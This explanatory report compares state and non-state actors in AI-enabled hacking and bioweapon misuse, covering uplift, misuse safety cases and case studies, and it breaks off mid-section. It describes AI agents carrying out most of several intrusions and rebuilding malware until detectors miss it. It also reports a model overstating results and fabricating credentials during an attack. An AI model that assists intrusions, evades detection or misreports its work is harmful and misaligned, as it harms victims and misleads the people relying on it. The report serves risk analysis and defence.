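# State and Non-State Actors in AI-Enabled Cyber and Biological Misuse

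## Attackers, uplift and what it means for one group to dominate

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI model to cause harm. Developers and governments give much of their attention to two forms of it: help with breaking into computer systems and help with making biological weapons. The evidence on the two looks quite different. Criminal groups and attackers associated with states already use general-purpose models in their hacking operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by an international panel of experts. According to the same review, several developers put extra safeguards on new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

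Safeguards designed to stop novices but not governments may address nearly all of the danger in biology, if novices are the people whom AI brings closest to causing a catastrophe. In hacking, the same safeguards may miss most of the danger if government hackers carry out the worst break-ins. Both premises are disputed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has taken a similar position on its biological safeguards. According to the Florida radio station WDBO, the company said that these safeguards on 2025 models such as Claude Opus 4 served mostly to keep novices away from dangerous content, because those models were too weak to help sophisticated users much.

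### Who the attackers are

A threat actor is a person or group that tries to use an AI model to cause harm. Arguments about misuse mostly turn on five classes of them:

- State-linked groups: groups that investigators judge to work for, or on behalf of, a government.
- Organised criminals: groups that hack, steal or extort for money.
- Lone operators: individuals with no group behind them, whatever their skill or motive.
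- Novices: people with little or no practical training in the field concerned. A gifted programmer is a novice in virology.
- Trained scientists: people with professional laboratory skills, whether or not a state employs them.

The classes overlap because they are defined by different criteria. "State-linked" and "criminal" describe who pays the attackers or what their purpose is, "novice" and "trained scientist" describe skill, and "lone operator" describes the number of people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on accounts that the company shut down, includes cases that are hard to classify. One subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. He fits "lone operator" and "state-linked group" equally well. A small team of Russian freelancers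 used Claude to write software for a swarm of armed drones and claimed to have money from the Ministry of Defence. Anthropic could not verify the claim and judged that the team was not a state entity. If the claim is true, the team arguably belongs in a different class, even though its work was the same.

Some researchers rank attackers by capability instead. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a five-step scale of hacking operations that runs from amateur attempts by hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) adapts a similar scale for cyber attackers and adds a four-step one for biology: a novice with a basic science education, a semi-skilled person at master's level, an expert team with laboratory access, and a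 state programme. These scales are convenient for modelling, but they put governments at the top by definition, so using them means assuming that state backing and skill go together. Anthropic's investigators report that in hacking, sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation.

The classes are still useful, but anyone who argues about "states" or "novices" should say whether the argument depends on the attackers' money, motive or skill. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) similarly advises AI companies to state openly what they assume about attackers' tools, skills and resources.

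### Uplift, and the arguments that depend on it

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the other tools they have. If a hobbyist can break into one small company in a hundred with free software, and five in a hundred with a model's help, the uplift is four companies in a hundred.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a trial that measured uplift. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave the internet-only plans an average score of 25%, compared with 63% for plans made with Claude Opus 4 and 42% for those made with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4. Every participant with Opus 4 still made at least one critical error. The trial is good evidence that the model improves plans on paper, but Anthropic concedes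 that it is hard to infer from this how much the model improves anyone's chance of carrying out an attack.

People also use "uplift" more broadly. Anthropic's threat investigators use it to mean the extra harm an attacker causes with AI, which they judge by speed, scale and depth. Murray and colleagues split it into a higher chance of success per attack, more attacks, and the ability to target bigger and better-defended victims.

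A misuse safety argument is a structured case, backed by evidence, that a model's safeguards keep the risk of deliberate misuse acceptably low. For example, a developer might show that skilled testers needed weeks to get a full set of dangerous answers out of a model, and that few real attackers would persist that long. Engineers in other industries call this kind of document a safety case, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition from a British defence standard. The paper distinguishes safety cases based on a model's inability to help with misuse from those based on safeguards.

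*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through a safety case based on safeguards for an imaginary developer. Experts write a set of harmful requests that covers the route to a weapon or attack. Paid testers then try to get the requests past the safeguards, and the developer records how many hours the safeguards delay them. Other experts estimate how an attacker's chance of success grows with time spent, and how much time attackers are willing to spend. The developer includes the delay in this estimate, because an attacker willing to spend three months makes less progress in that time when safeguards slow the work. Testing continues after release, and if the estimated risk heads towards a preset limit, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict the model.

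An exclusion is a class of attacker that a misuse safety argument does not claim to stop. Clymer and colleagues limit their argument to individuals with less than $30,000 to spend, so every well-funded team is an exclusion. They also claim, early in the argument, that the model can add to the risk only by helping novices along one specified route. If that claim is false, the model could be dangerous even if every later step is sound.

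Developers can have two different reasons for excluding a class of attackers. They may believe the model gives that class no real uplift, which was Anthropic's reason for its 2025 models, in which case the exclusion leaves little danger unaddressed. Or they may believe the class would get round the safeguards anyway, in which case the danger it poses remains. Anterola and colleagues offer rough numbers for the second case. They guess that if a developer offered a model only to vetted customers, exposure to the least skilled cyber attackers would fall to 0.1% of its level under public access. Exposure to state-level attackers, who can use front companies or pose as legitimate customers, would fall only to 9%. They label these figures as unsourced assumptions, but it is hard to dispute that vetting would reduce exposure to state-level attackers less.

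Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, including the risk from attackers the developer did not set out to stop. If filters stop nine in ten novices but no state-linked groups, the residual risk comes from the remaining novices and all of the state-linked groups. Some developers and outside researchers have begun to use safeguard tests to estimate residual risk, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Such an estimate is misleading if it covers only the attackers the developer set out to stop.

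### A formula for the risk that AI adds

For one class of attacker, the yearly risk that AI adds is roughly

added risk = N × (p₁ − p₀) × H

where N is the number of attempts in a year, p₀ is the chance that an attempt succeeds without AI, p₁ is the chance with AI, and H is the harm of one success. The developer's total is the sum over all classes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion to Murray and colleagues' study, builds on the same three quantities (attempts, chance of success and harm) and offers them for hacking and biological weapons alike. The model in Clymer and colleagues' safety case also reduces to this formula, with p₁ and p₀ as averages over attackers who are willing to spend different amounts of time.

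The middle term is a difference in probability, but trials often report uplift as a ratio, and the two can give very different results. If a novice's chance of success triples from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, and a skilled team's rises from 40% to 44%, the novice has by far the larger uplift as a ratio, but the team's rise in probability is 2,000 times greater. Novices then dominate only if there are vastly more of them or their successes do vastly more harm.

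A similar problem arises within p₁. An attack takes several steps, and its chance of success is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier ones worked. Suppose, generously, that the scores in Anthropic's trial were the chances of producing a workable plan, and that a novice would then complete the laboratory work and the release one time in a thousand. The overall chance would rise from 0.025% to 0.063%, which is still a factor of 2.5 but an increase of less than 0.05 percentage points.

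For brevity the formula holds N fixed, as Clymer and colleagues do. AI may well raise N too, by making an attack cheap enough to bother with or by drawing in people who would never have tried. If attempts go from N₀ to N₁, the added risk becomes

N₀ × (p₁ − p₀) × H + (N₁ − N₀) × p₁ × H

If attackers make 100 attempts, each success causes $1 million of harm, and AI raises the chance of success from 10% to 20%, AI adds $10 million of expected harm. If AI also brings in 50 new attempts with the same 20% chance of success, those add another $10 million. The short formula leaves out the new attempts, so it misses half of the total.

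The size of this effect in practice is unclear. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which looks at AI as a planning aid for would-be attackers, judges a near-term rise in attempts "a realistic possibility" and a later rise, with more capable AI agents, likely. It also notes that several plots in 2025 involved AI, with little sign that AI made them more effective. Murray and colleagues modelled nine types of cyberattack and found that no single factor explained the added risk. The number of attackers, attempts per attacker, success rates and damage each contributed for at least one type of attack. AI did not consistently favour weak attackers over strong ones. Their inputs are estimates from experts and from language models playing the role of experts, and they advise against relying on the exact numbers.

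### Three meanings of "dominate"

The claim that states dominate AI-enabled hacking, or that novices dominate the biological risk, could mean at least three things. The group might make up the largest share of misusers. It might account for the largest share of serious operations that investigators have found and made public. Or it might account for the largest share of expected harm, which the formula estimates.

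Here is an invented year in the life of one model, in which each misuser makes one attempt:

| Class | Misusers | Serious known operations | Rise in chance of success | Harm of one success | Expected harm added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novices | 10,000 | 1 | 1 percentage point | $10,000 | $1 million |
| State-linked groups | 20 | 12 | 5 percentage points | $20 million | $20 million |
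| Trained scientists | 5 | 0 | 0.1 percentage points | $10 billion | $50 million |

Novices dominate by number, state-linked groups by presence in the public record, and trained scientists by expected harm. The scientists' lead in expected harm would be almost impossible to observe, because AI adds one successful attack by a scientist every 200 years. Someone who kept perfect records for a decade would have about a 95% chance of seeing no such attack. Real records are far from perfect, since companies publish their most notable cases rather than a typical sample. Anthropic reasons similarly about pathogens that could start a pandemic, holding that the expected harm can be substantial even if attempts are rare.

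Anterola and colleagues' model of cybercrime divides an estimated $500 billion of yearly damage among five tiers of attacker. The least skilled tier makes nearly all the attempts, while the state-level tier does the most harm per success, up to $10 billion. The middle tier, which carries out ransomware attacks and data theft against large companies, causes the largest share of total damage, $150 billion. In the model, AI adds $68 billion of harm. The least skilled tier accounts for the largest share of this, about $26 billion, and the state-level tier for almost none.

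I would not read that last result as evidence about states. Anterola and colleagues assume that current models barely help operations at that level, and they count only the extra attempts that result from AI, which leaves out any help to state hackers who were already active. They acknowledge that the large share of low-skill crime is a modelling choice. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) says, by contrast, that a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the harm, and that the offensive risk often comes from a few highly capable attackers. Even so, this would not show that states dominate, since highly capable attackers can also be criminals.

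Expected harm is the most important meaning for a developer because it determines how much risk remains after safeguards stop a particular group. In the invented year, safeguards that stopped every novice and nobody else would stop more than 99% of misusers but remove only $1 million of the $71 million in added harm. Expected harm is also the hardest of the three to establish. If a scientist's success did $1 billion of damage instead of $10 billion, the scientists' share would fall to $5 million and state-linked groups would account for the most harm. Breach reports and loss surveys can help narrow such a guess for hacking, but Anterola and colleagues point out that sophisticated biological attacks have no past outcomes to check it against.

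## The case that states lead AI-enabled hacking

Those who think states lead AI-enabled hacking argue that state-linked groups have carried out the most capable and most damaging AI-assisted operations on record. They add that these groups go after material whose loss does unusual harm, such as weapons designs or a foreign ministry's mail. Both claims can be true even if criminals make far more attempts. The case depends on evidence about capability (how much of a break-in the attackers could hand over to AI) and consequences (what they stole or damaged), and the evidence about capability is stronger.

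### GTG-1002, the first AI-orchestrated campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software, to break into other organisations' computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) names the group GTG-1002 and describes it as Chinese and state-sponsored. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic spent ten days investigating the extent of the operation, during which it banned accounts, warned the affected organisations and brought in the authorities.

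An AI-orchestrated intrusion is a break-in in which AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps) do most of the work, while people set goals and approve key decisions. GTG-1002 built a framework that ran several copies of Claude together and kept track of progress over several days. Anthropic divides the work into six phases:

| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
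| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing targets | Very little | Named the targets and started the campaign |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at the same time | Almost nothing |
| Finding a way in | Looked for weaknesses, wrote and tested an attack, reported its findings | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack |
| Moving through the network | Collected login details and worked out which systems they opened | Reviewed the login details and authorised access to especially sensitive systems |
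| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Decided what to take |
| Keeping records | Documented the operation so that another operator could resume it | Nothing |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Its investigators inferred this from the pattern and pace of requests, which peaked at several per second, faster than anyone could type. In one of Anthropic's two examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and people spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours going through a database, and people spent five to 20 minutes. People therefore contributed between 1% and 14% of the time in these examples, a little below the 10 to 20% of total effort Anthropic gives for the whole campaign. The overall figure presumably includes choosing the targets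 and setting up.

The 80 to 90% figure describes how the work was divided between AI and people. A group can delegate nearly all of the work to AI and still depend on people who know which networks are worth entering and which files a ministry at home would want. GTG-1002's operators kept those decisions for themselves. Delegating that much was still a large change from a June 2025 case that Anthropic uses for comparison, in which people directed the operation throughout.

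Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions, although the victims included major technology companies and government agencies. Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made things up. It claimed to have login details that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check everything it reported, which slowed them down. In November 2025 Anthropic regarded these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

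### How far outsiders can check the story

Anthropic asserts that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored without giving its grounds. Some details fit a state-linked group. The operation was well funded and professionally coordinated, the attackers looked for material of intelligence value, and Anthropic found signs that they passed their access to other teams for longer-term use. Sharing access with other teams would rule out a lone operator but not a private contractor, and none of these details points to China in particular.

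Other descriptions of the campaign attribute it less firmly. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of hacking groups and their methods, attributes it to "a likely China nexus espionage actor". Anthropic itself later called it "suspected state-sponsored" in its September 2026 threat report. MITRE's entry appears to rest on Anthropic's account, so it does not independently confirm that the campaign happened as described.

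Other security firms could not easily confirm Anthropic's November 2025 report, because it names no victims and contains none of the technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that would let them search their own records for the same group. A sceptic could add that the story promotes the abilities of a model Anthropic sells. But the company also volunteered that the model fabricated results and that the attackers succeeded only a few times, details it would have had reason to omit from an advertisement.

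The claim about automation deserves more confidence than the claim about the Chinese state. Anthropic can see from its own model's logs how much work the model did, but it can't see as clearly who was paying the operators.

Even if the attribution is right, GTG-1002 did not depend on anything that only a government could afford. The group relied overwhelmingly on freely available security-testing software, and most of its own development work went into connecting that software to Claude. Anthropic concluded that less experienced and less well-funded groups could potentially run similar attacks, and by September 2026 its investigators had seen the same method in every class of attacker they looked at. The state-linked group used the method first, but its lead may have lasted only months. The view that states lead holds in 2026 only if they have done more with the method than other attackers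 have.

### GTG-20006 and the war in Ukraine

The best evidence that states lead AI-enabled hacking comes from a Russian group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 and disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The group spied on governments, armed forces and arms companies, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations, including some that the group broke into and others that it was only planning to attack. The count is probably low, since the group scanned the email and remote-access systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government bodies alone.

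The attribution is better supported in this case. One of the operators was a Russian speaker whose targets and methods fitted Russian state espionage, and Anthropic's conclusion agrees with public reporting that ties the group to Midnight Blizzard. The US and UK governments say Midnight Blizzard is part of the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft (2026) investigated part of the same activity, a campaign that took over Wi-Fi networks at hotels and similar venues, and attributed it to a sub-group of Midnight Blizzard because of its choice of victims and technical similarities to earlier operations. Microsoft also found that the sub-group used AI to support "a significant portion" of its operations. This evidence is not fully independent, because Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with the investigation, but Microsoft had its own view of the malware and the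 affected networks. No one outside Anthropic has offered as much evidence for GTG-1002.

Anthropic's investigators were most impressed by how GTG-20006 maintained its tools. Espionage groups normally use a piece of malicious software until security companies learn to detect it, then have to build something new, which takes time and skilled people. GTG-20006 gave this job to AI agents, which monitored whether security products could detect the group's software. If one did, the agents altered, rebuilt and retested the software until no product detected it and it was ready to use against new victims. People stepped in mainly to adjust the workflows.

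If this works reliably, defenders spend more effort on each detection than attackers spend getting past it. Anthropic says that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get past detections faster than defenders can produce them, but it does not report how long a rebuild took or how many victims the group reached as a result. The technique works best against defences that recognise known files. It is much less effective against defenders who watch for unusual behaviour, such as an account suddenly exporting a whole mailbox.

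The group also used AI to research targets, set up the infrastructure for fraudulent emails, carry out parts of the break-ins directly, and extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. None of the hacking cases Anthropic reported from this period involved Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, so the group did all this with weaker ones.

The thefts themselves are the strongest evidence on consequences that anyone has published about a state-linked group using AI:

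- The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. It also stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out the product's design, its suppliers and the details of an unannounced product.
- It took mail records from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute.
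- It took over WhatsApp accounts and exported conversations in Russian and Ukrainian. Its targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials.
- From a government technology authority in North Africa it took more than 300,000 national identity records, along with registry data on over half a million companies.

The group compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, and used that access to send malicious software to guests' phones and computers. Investigators disagree somewhat about the purpose. According to Microsoft, the security company ReliaQuest thought the attackers wanted the accounts of business travellers. Anthropic, which could see the group's planning, found that it was particularly interested in people associated with Ukraine, including officials and drone manufacturers. Both could be true if the group collected data from many guests and then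 picked out the ones it cared about.

It is harder to say how much of this the group would have achieved without AI. Midnight Blizzard was breaking into government mail systems long before it had capable models, and Microsoft judged that one of the main techniques in the hotel campaign was not fundamentally new. In the formula for added risk, H is plainly high, but p₀, the chance of success without AI, was probably high too. That limits how much of the harm can be attributed to AI, unless AI let the same people attack many more targets.

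### What other state-linked groups did with AI

GTG-1002 and GTG-20006 were exceptions. In late 2025, most state-linked groups were using AI for simpler tasks. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) is the broadest survey of that period. It covers the last quarter of 2025 and focuses mainly on attackers who used Google's model, Gemini.

An Iranian group, APT42, used Gemini to find official email addresses and to research the business partners of people it wanted to approach. It also gave the model a target's biography and asked for a persona that the target would respond to. UNC2970, a North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters, used Gemini to gather information on defence and cybersecurity companies, including specific technical jobs and their salaries. Google's analysts point out that this kind of use is hard for a developer to spot because it looks much like ordinary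 professional research.

The Chinese groups did more technical work. APT31 used Gemini to analyse possible weaknesses and draw up testing plans against specific targets in the United States. UNC795 used the model several days a week to fix code and do research, and tried to build an AI system for finding flaws in software. Gemini refused the group's requests that broke Google's rules. Temp.HEX compiled information on separatist organisations and on individuals, including some in Pakistan. Google did not see it attack those people as a result, although it soon added similar targets in Pakistan to its campaign.

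Google lists Russia as the fourth government whose hackers or propagandists used AI, but the Russian activity it describes is propaganda. GTG-20006 was becoming active on Claude in the same months, but someone who saw only Gemini's records would have thought Russia the least interesting of the four.

Google judged that no state-linked group had yet achieved "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". The groups had become more productive at research, deception and writing software. OpenAI had come to a similar view a few months earlier, in October 2025, when it saw no evidence that attackers were getting novel offensive capabilities from its models, according to IT Brew (2025). That month, OpenAI (2025) banned the accounts of a cluster of users whose targets, including Taiwan's semiconductor industry, matched the needs of Chinese intelligence. They had used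 ChatGPT to write scripts and fraudulent emails.

These assessments seem to contradict Anthropic, which in November 2025 described GTG-1002's campaign as a fundamental shift. This is partly because each company mainly sees how its own model is used, and the group may have preferred Claude. But the companies were also answering somewhat different questions. GTG-1002 used existing tools against ordinary weaknesses, so it had no breakthrough capability in the sense of doing something skilled hackers could not, but it needed far fewer hours of skilled work. That counts as a fundamental shift only if a shortage of skilled labour was what had been holding attackers back, which it probably was for state-linked groups with long target lists.

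In a 2026 follow-up to the tracker, Google described attackers as "shifting toward agentic workflows", with AI-enabled malware that could choose its next commands based on the state of the victim's system. SecurityWeek reported that Google had found a Chinese group experimenting with an automated system for breaking into networks and carrying out the work that follows.

### Speed and scale in autumn 2026

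By October 2026, state-linked groups were running AI-orchestrated intrusions against hundreds of organisations at once. The two largest campaigns used ARTEX, a framework in which a team of AI agents carries out a penetration test, an attempt to break into a system to find its weak points. A Chinese security engineer released ARTEX publicly earlier that year and stopped sharing it in October because of the misuse. Since anyone could download it until then, its use in an attack is not evidence of state backing, and investigators have not tied every ARTEX attack to a government.

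Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes one of these campaigns to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese government. The group attacked ConnectWise, a supplier of IT management software, and used credentials stolen from its backup service to try to enter the systems of that service's customers. Greig's *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (2026) reports that Microsoft made the connection by matching internet addresses that ConnectWise had published with ones from Microsoft's own investigations.

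The attack's pace made headlines. Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, quotes Microsoft's researchers as saying that the attackers reached more than 2,250 tenants (separate customer environments) at 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute. A simple script could try passwords that fast, and nearly all of the attempts seem to have failed. Microsoft counted over 111,000 failed sign-ins on 11 October, which would take less than 40 minutes at the full rate, and locked accounts produced almost 98% of the activity it recorded.

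The speed of the successful break-ins is more telling. In several cases, Greig reports, Storm-0940 went from first targeting an organisation to gaining privileged, administrator-level access in less than three hours. Most of its targeting failed, but Microsoft says the group gained lasting privileged access at "many organizations". Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* found that the security company's own data fitted Microsoft's account, with an operator directing scripted tools. This is stronger evidence of automation than of AI, since scripts can run without a model.

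CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), published about a week after Microsoft's announcement, describes a Chinese espionage group first identified in 2021. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that from 17 October Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organisations, including several foreign ministries, the offices of a European country's president and prime minister, and 19 US organisations in fields such as semiconductors, defence and nuclear technology. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers broke into nine of the targets and continued operating inside them. The human operator told the AI agents what to look for and otherwise mostly let them run. In one intrusion, the planning agents alone took in about 1.4 billion tokens, or roughly a billion words, though much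 of this was presumably the same material repeated.

Nine out of 200 is a success rate of under 5%. If the "handful" in GTG-1002's case was five, that group succeeded with about one target in six. The lower rate is not enough to conclude that attackers were getting worse, because CrowdStrike published less than two weeks after the campaign began and counted only confirmed cases, and the two companies may define success differently. The number of targets rose sevenfold over about a year, in campaigns by two different groups. CrowdStrike's analysts similarly interpret Vapor Panda's use of ARTEX as a way for a small team to pursue more targets than it could by hand, while its mission stays the same. In the formula, that is mainly a rise in N, the number of attempts.

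A modest success rate is therefore not very reassuring. A group that breaks into one organisation in 20 will do well if it can try another 200 with little effort. But the agents still need something to exploit. In one intrusion, Vapor Panda's operator supplied authentication keys that the victim had not changed since 2022. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike, who tested ARTEX himself, found that it did what a human tester would do at a scale and speed no human could match, but added, "It's not magic." *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare* (Sabin, 2026) reports his remarks, along with Google's finding that one China-linked group had gained deep access to a victim's network in as little as 15 minutes.

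Vapor Panda ran ARTEX on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek together with a commercial model that CrowdStrike has not identified. Attackers seem to combine models often. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes attackers who use different models at different points in their work, alongside conventional tools. A developer that banned Vapor Panda's accounts might therefore only slow the group down.

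### Sabotage, theft and the part AI played

Espionage is slow to do visible harm, so supporters of the view that states lead might prefer to point to several more dramatic attacks in the autumn of 2026. Sabin describes attackers who tampered with refrigeration systems at dozens of European supermarkets in a single night and spoiled the food. French blood banks were affected too. A former senior FBI official found it hard to imagine that a government was not responsible and called Russia "a reasonable first suspect". Others suggested Iran, which US investigators already suspected of attacks on freezers at military bases. In the same week, North Korean hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

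Neither event is good evidence about AI. As Sabin notes, nothing clearly connects the refrigeration attacks to AI or even to automation, and attacking poorly protected cooling systems does not take sophisticated tools. In the Binance case, the analysis company Chainalysis thinks the thieves probably used automation after the theft to move the money and hide their tracks, but this need not have involved a language model. If AI only made the laundering somewhat faster, most of the $6.3 billion in harm would have happened anyway.

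North Korea's use of AI to place its own people inside companies is better documented. According to CrowdStrike (2026), a North Korean group used AI-enhanced personas and US front companies to get remote jobs at technology firms, and sent the income to the country's weapons programmes. AI helped the group get hired, and the employers then gave it access to their systems. Among intrusions in the sector in which a person was actively working on the victim's systems, this group accounted for 47% of the state-sponsored ones. But financially motivated attackers were behind 65% of the total, which counts against the claim that states lead by volume.

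Most of the operations in which AI clearly played a part are thus espionage, and their harm depends on what a government does with what it learns. If Russian engineers used the stolen vision software to make Ukrainian drones miss their targets, Ukraine would lose equipment and lives, and those losses would not appear in any company's breach report. Such possible losses are a serious reason to rank state-linked groups first by expected harm, although nobody has measured them.

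## The case that criminals and lone operators have caught up

Large break-ins used to take a lot of skilled labour. Attackers had to map networks, write or adapt tools and read through the stolen data, and few criminals could pay enough people to do it. Those who think criminals and lone operators have caught up with states argue that AI now supplies most of this labour and much of the skill. They think the claim that states dominate was more accurate in 2025 than in late 2026.

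In September 2026 Anthropic said AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individuals. By then GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker its investigators examined. Their examples are a state espionage operator, a few criminals and a lone hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause). Each sustained a campaign against several victims, work that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

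Free software helps explain how the method spread so quickly. GTG-1002 had to write its own software to connect Claude to its tools, but by 2026 anyone could download a framework such as PentAGI that does much of this work.

If criminals and lone operators have caught up, some of the evidence about states is also weaker. Otto (2026) points out in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* that for decades investigators treated sophisticated operations as a sign of state backing and crude ones as the work of amateurs or petty criminals. The professional coordination of GTG-1002's campaign would have been a better clue to its sponsor in 2020 than it is now.

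Anthropic's finding is about what each class of attacker can do, and one good example from each class is enough to support it. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so the finding doesn't show how many criminals work this way.

### The ShinyHunters thefts

The best-documented criminal example involves ShinyHunters, a collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it unless they pay. Anthropic disrupted several clusters of accounts run by people it suspects are affiliates. They used different tools, but all collected login details in bulk, tested them, broke in, copied the customer database, and then sold the data or demanded a ransom.

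One French-speaking affiliate automated the collection of keys and passwords. Ten cloud servers downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for credentials that developers had left in the code. A second system gathered stolen access keys from GitHub, a site where programmers store their work. The two systems led to most of the affiliate's confirmed breaches.

The affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records and hundreds of thousands of national identifiers. They also got into airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. They claimed they could control the charging current of electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, though Anthropic reports this only as a claim.

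Another affiliate specialised in attacking suppliers. The affiliate broke into a company that sells software over the internet and extracted data belonging to about 200 of the company's customers. The affiliate then copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, which work like temporary passes to an account, from over 40 corporate tenants in about 34 hours. According to Anthropic, AI agents did nearly all of the work. In a separate attack on a software supplier, the attacker took data from thousands of the supplier's customers.

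These numbers look better than those of the state-linked campaigns in October 2026, when CrowdStrike confirmed that Vapor Panda had broken into nine of its 200 or so targets. But the two are hard to compare, because one break-in at a supplier can expose hundreds of customers, whereas Vapor Panda had to break into each target separately.

Speed is easier to compare. In one case, an affiliate went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Storm-0940, the Chinese state-aligned group, took less than three hours to gain privileged access in its faster break-ins. The affiliate had a head start, because its three hours began with the token already stolen, while Microsoft timed Storm-0940 from when it first targeted an organisation. Even so, the criminals worked at about the pace of a state-linked group.

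It is less clear that AI closed a skill gap in these cases. ShinyHunters had already carried out several large data thefts, so its affiliates may well have had a good chance of succeeding without AI. Better evidence that AI made up for missing skill is that Anthropic's investigators found operators often did not understand the systems they had entered. The operators gave the AI a general goal, such as finding a use for a stolen password, and let it write and run scripts until it succeeded.

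The affiliates still made careless mistakes when using AI. The French-speaking one exposed the address of a server used in the attacks, along with several keys to the messaging bots that handled the stolen data. A spy who hopes to read a ministry's mail for a year has to avoid such mistakes, but an extortionist can often succeed despite them because he will contact the victim within days anyway.

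### Lone operators, and who pays for the computing

The hacktivist case gives more support to the claim about skill. In the spring of 2026, a single French speaker used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and companies that supply them with software. Claude helped the attacker build and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites, and the exploit worked on at least four sites. The attacker also took about 140,000 records from a platform for managing political campaigns, some of which showed people's political opinions.

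At one victim, the hacktivist planted hidden backdoors and tampered with the backups so that restoring the site would infect it again. Security companies associate this kind of persistence with "advanced persistent threats", their term for well-resourced groups, usually states, that stay inside a network for a long time. Anthropic says AI is turning low-level hacktivists into advanced persistent threats, but it does not say how capable this person was beforehand. Someone who can manage a team of AI agents and design a custom scanner may already have been a good hacker. The case is therefore strong evidence that one person can now do a team's work, but weaker evidence that an unskilled person can.

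Criminals have avoided the cost of running AI agents for weeks by stealing API keys, the codes that let a program use a paid AI service at the key owner's expense. That cost might otherwise have preserved some of the states' advantage. The hacktivist ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. ShinyHunters affiliates used a key from one victim for about three weeks while they attacked other organisations. Stolen keys also help conceal the criminals, because the AI company sees their activity under a legitimate customer's name.

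A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50020 attacked AI companies to try to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The attacker had earlier taken about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim, during a period of attacks on hotel-booking and financial technology platforms, and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. The attacker then tricked an AI supplier's automated testing system into revealing its keys, and tried similar techniques on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. Every attempt to reach the unreleased model failed, although criminals could steal the use of models already on sale.

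At least two members of a group in Changsha, in China's Hunan province, were undergraduates, yet the group did work that few people could once do. Its AI agents searched security products and network equipment for flaws around the clock, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in a month. The operators confirmed several previously unknown flaws in their own lab. Anthropic describes the work as espionage, and some of the group's information-gathering matched the interests of Chinese intelligence, but Anthropic names no sponsor. If the students worked for the government, their work is evidence that states still lead. Even then, if undergraduates can do this work, a criminal gang can hire some too, and the government has lost much of its advantage over the gang.

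### A year of banned accounts

Individual cases are weak evidence of how attackers in general are changing. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample includes only banned accounts with enough detail to match the users' activity to MITRE's catalogue of hacking methods.

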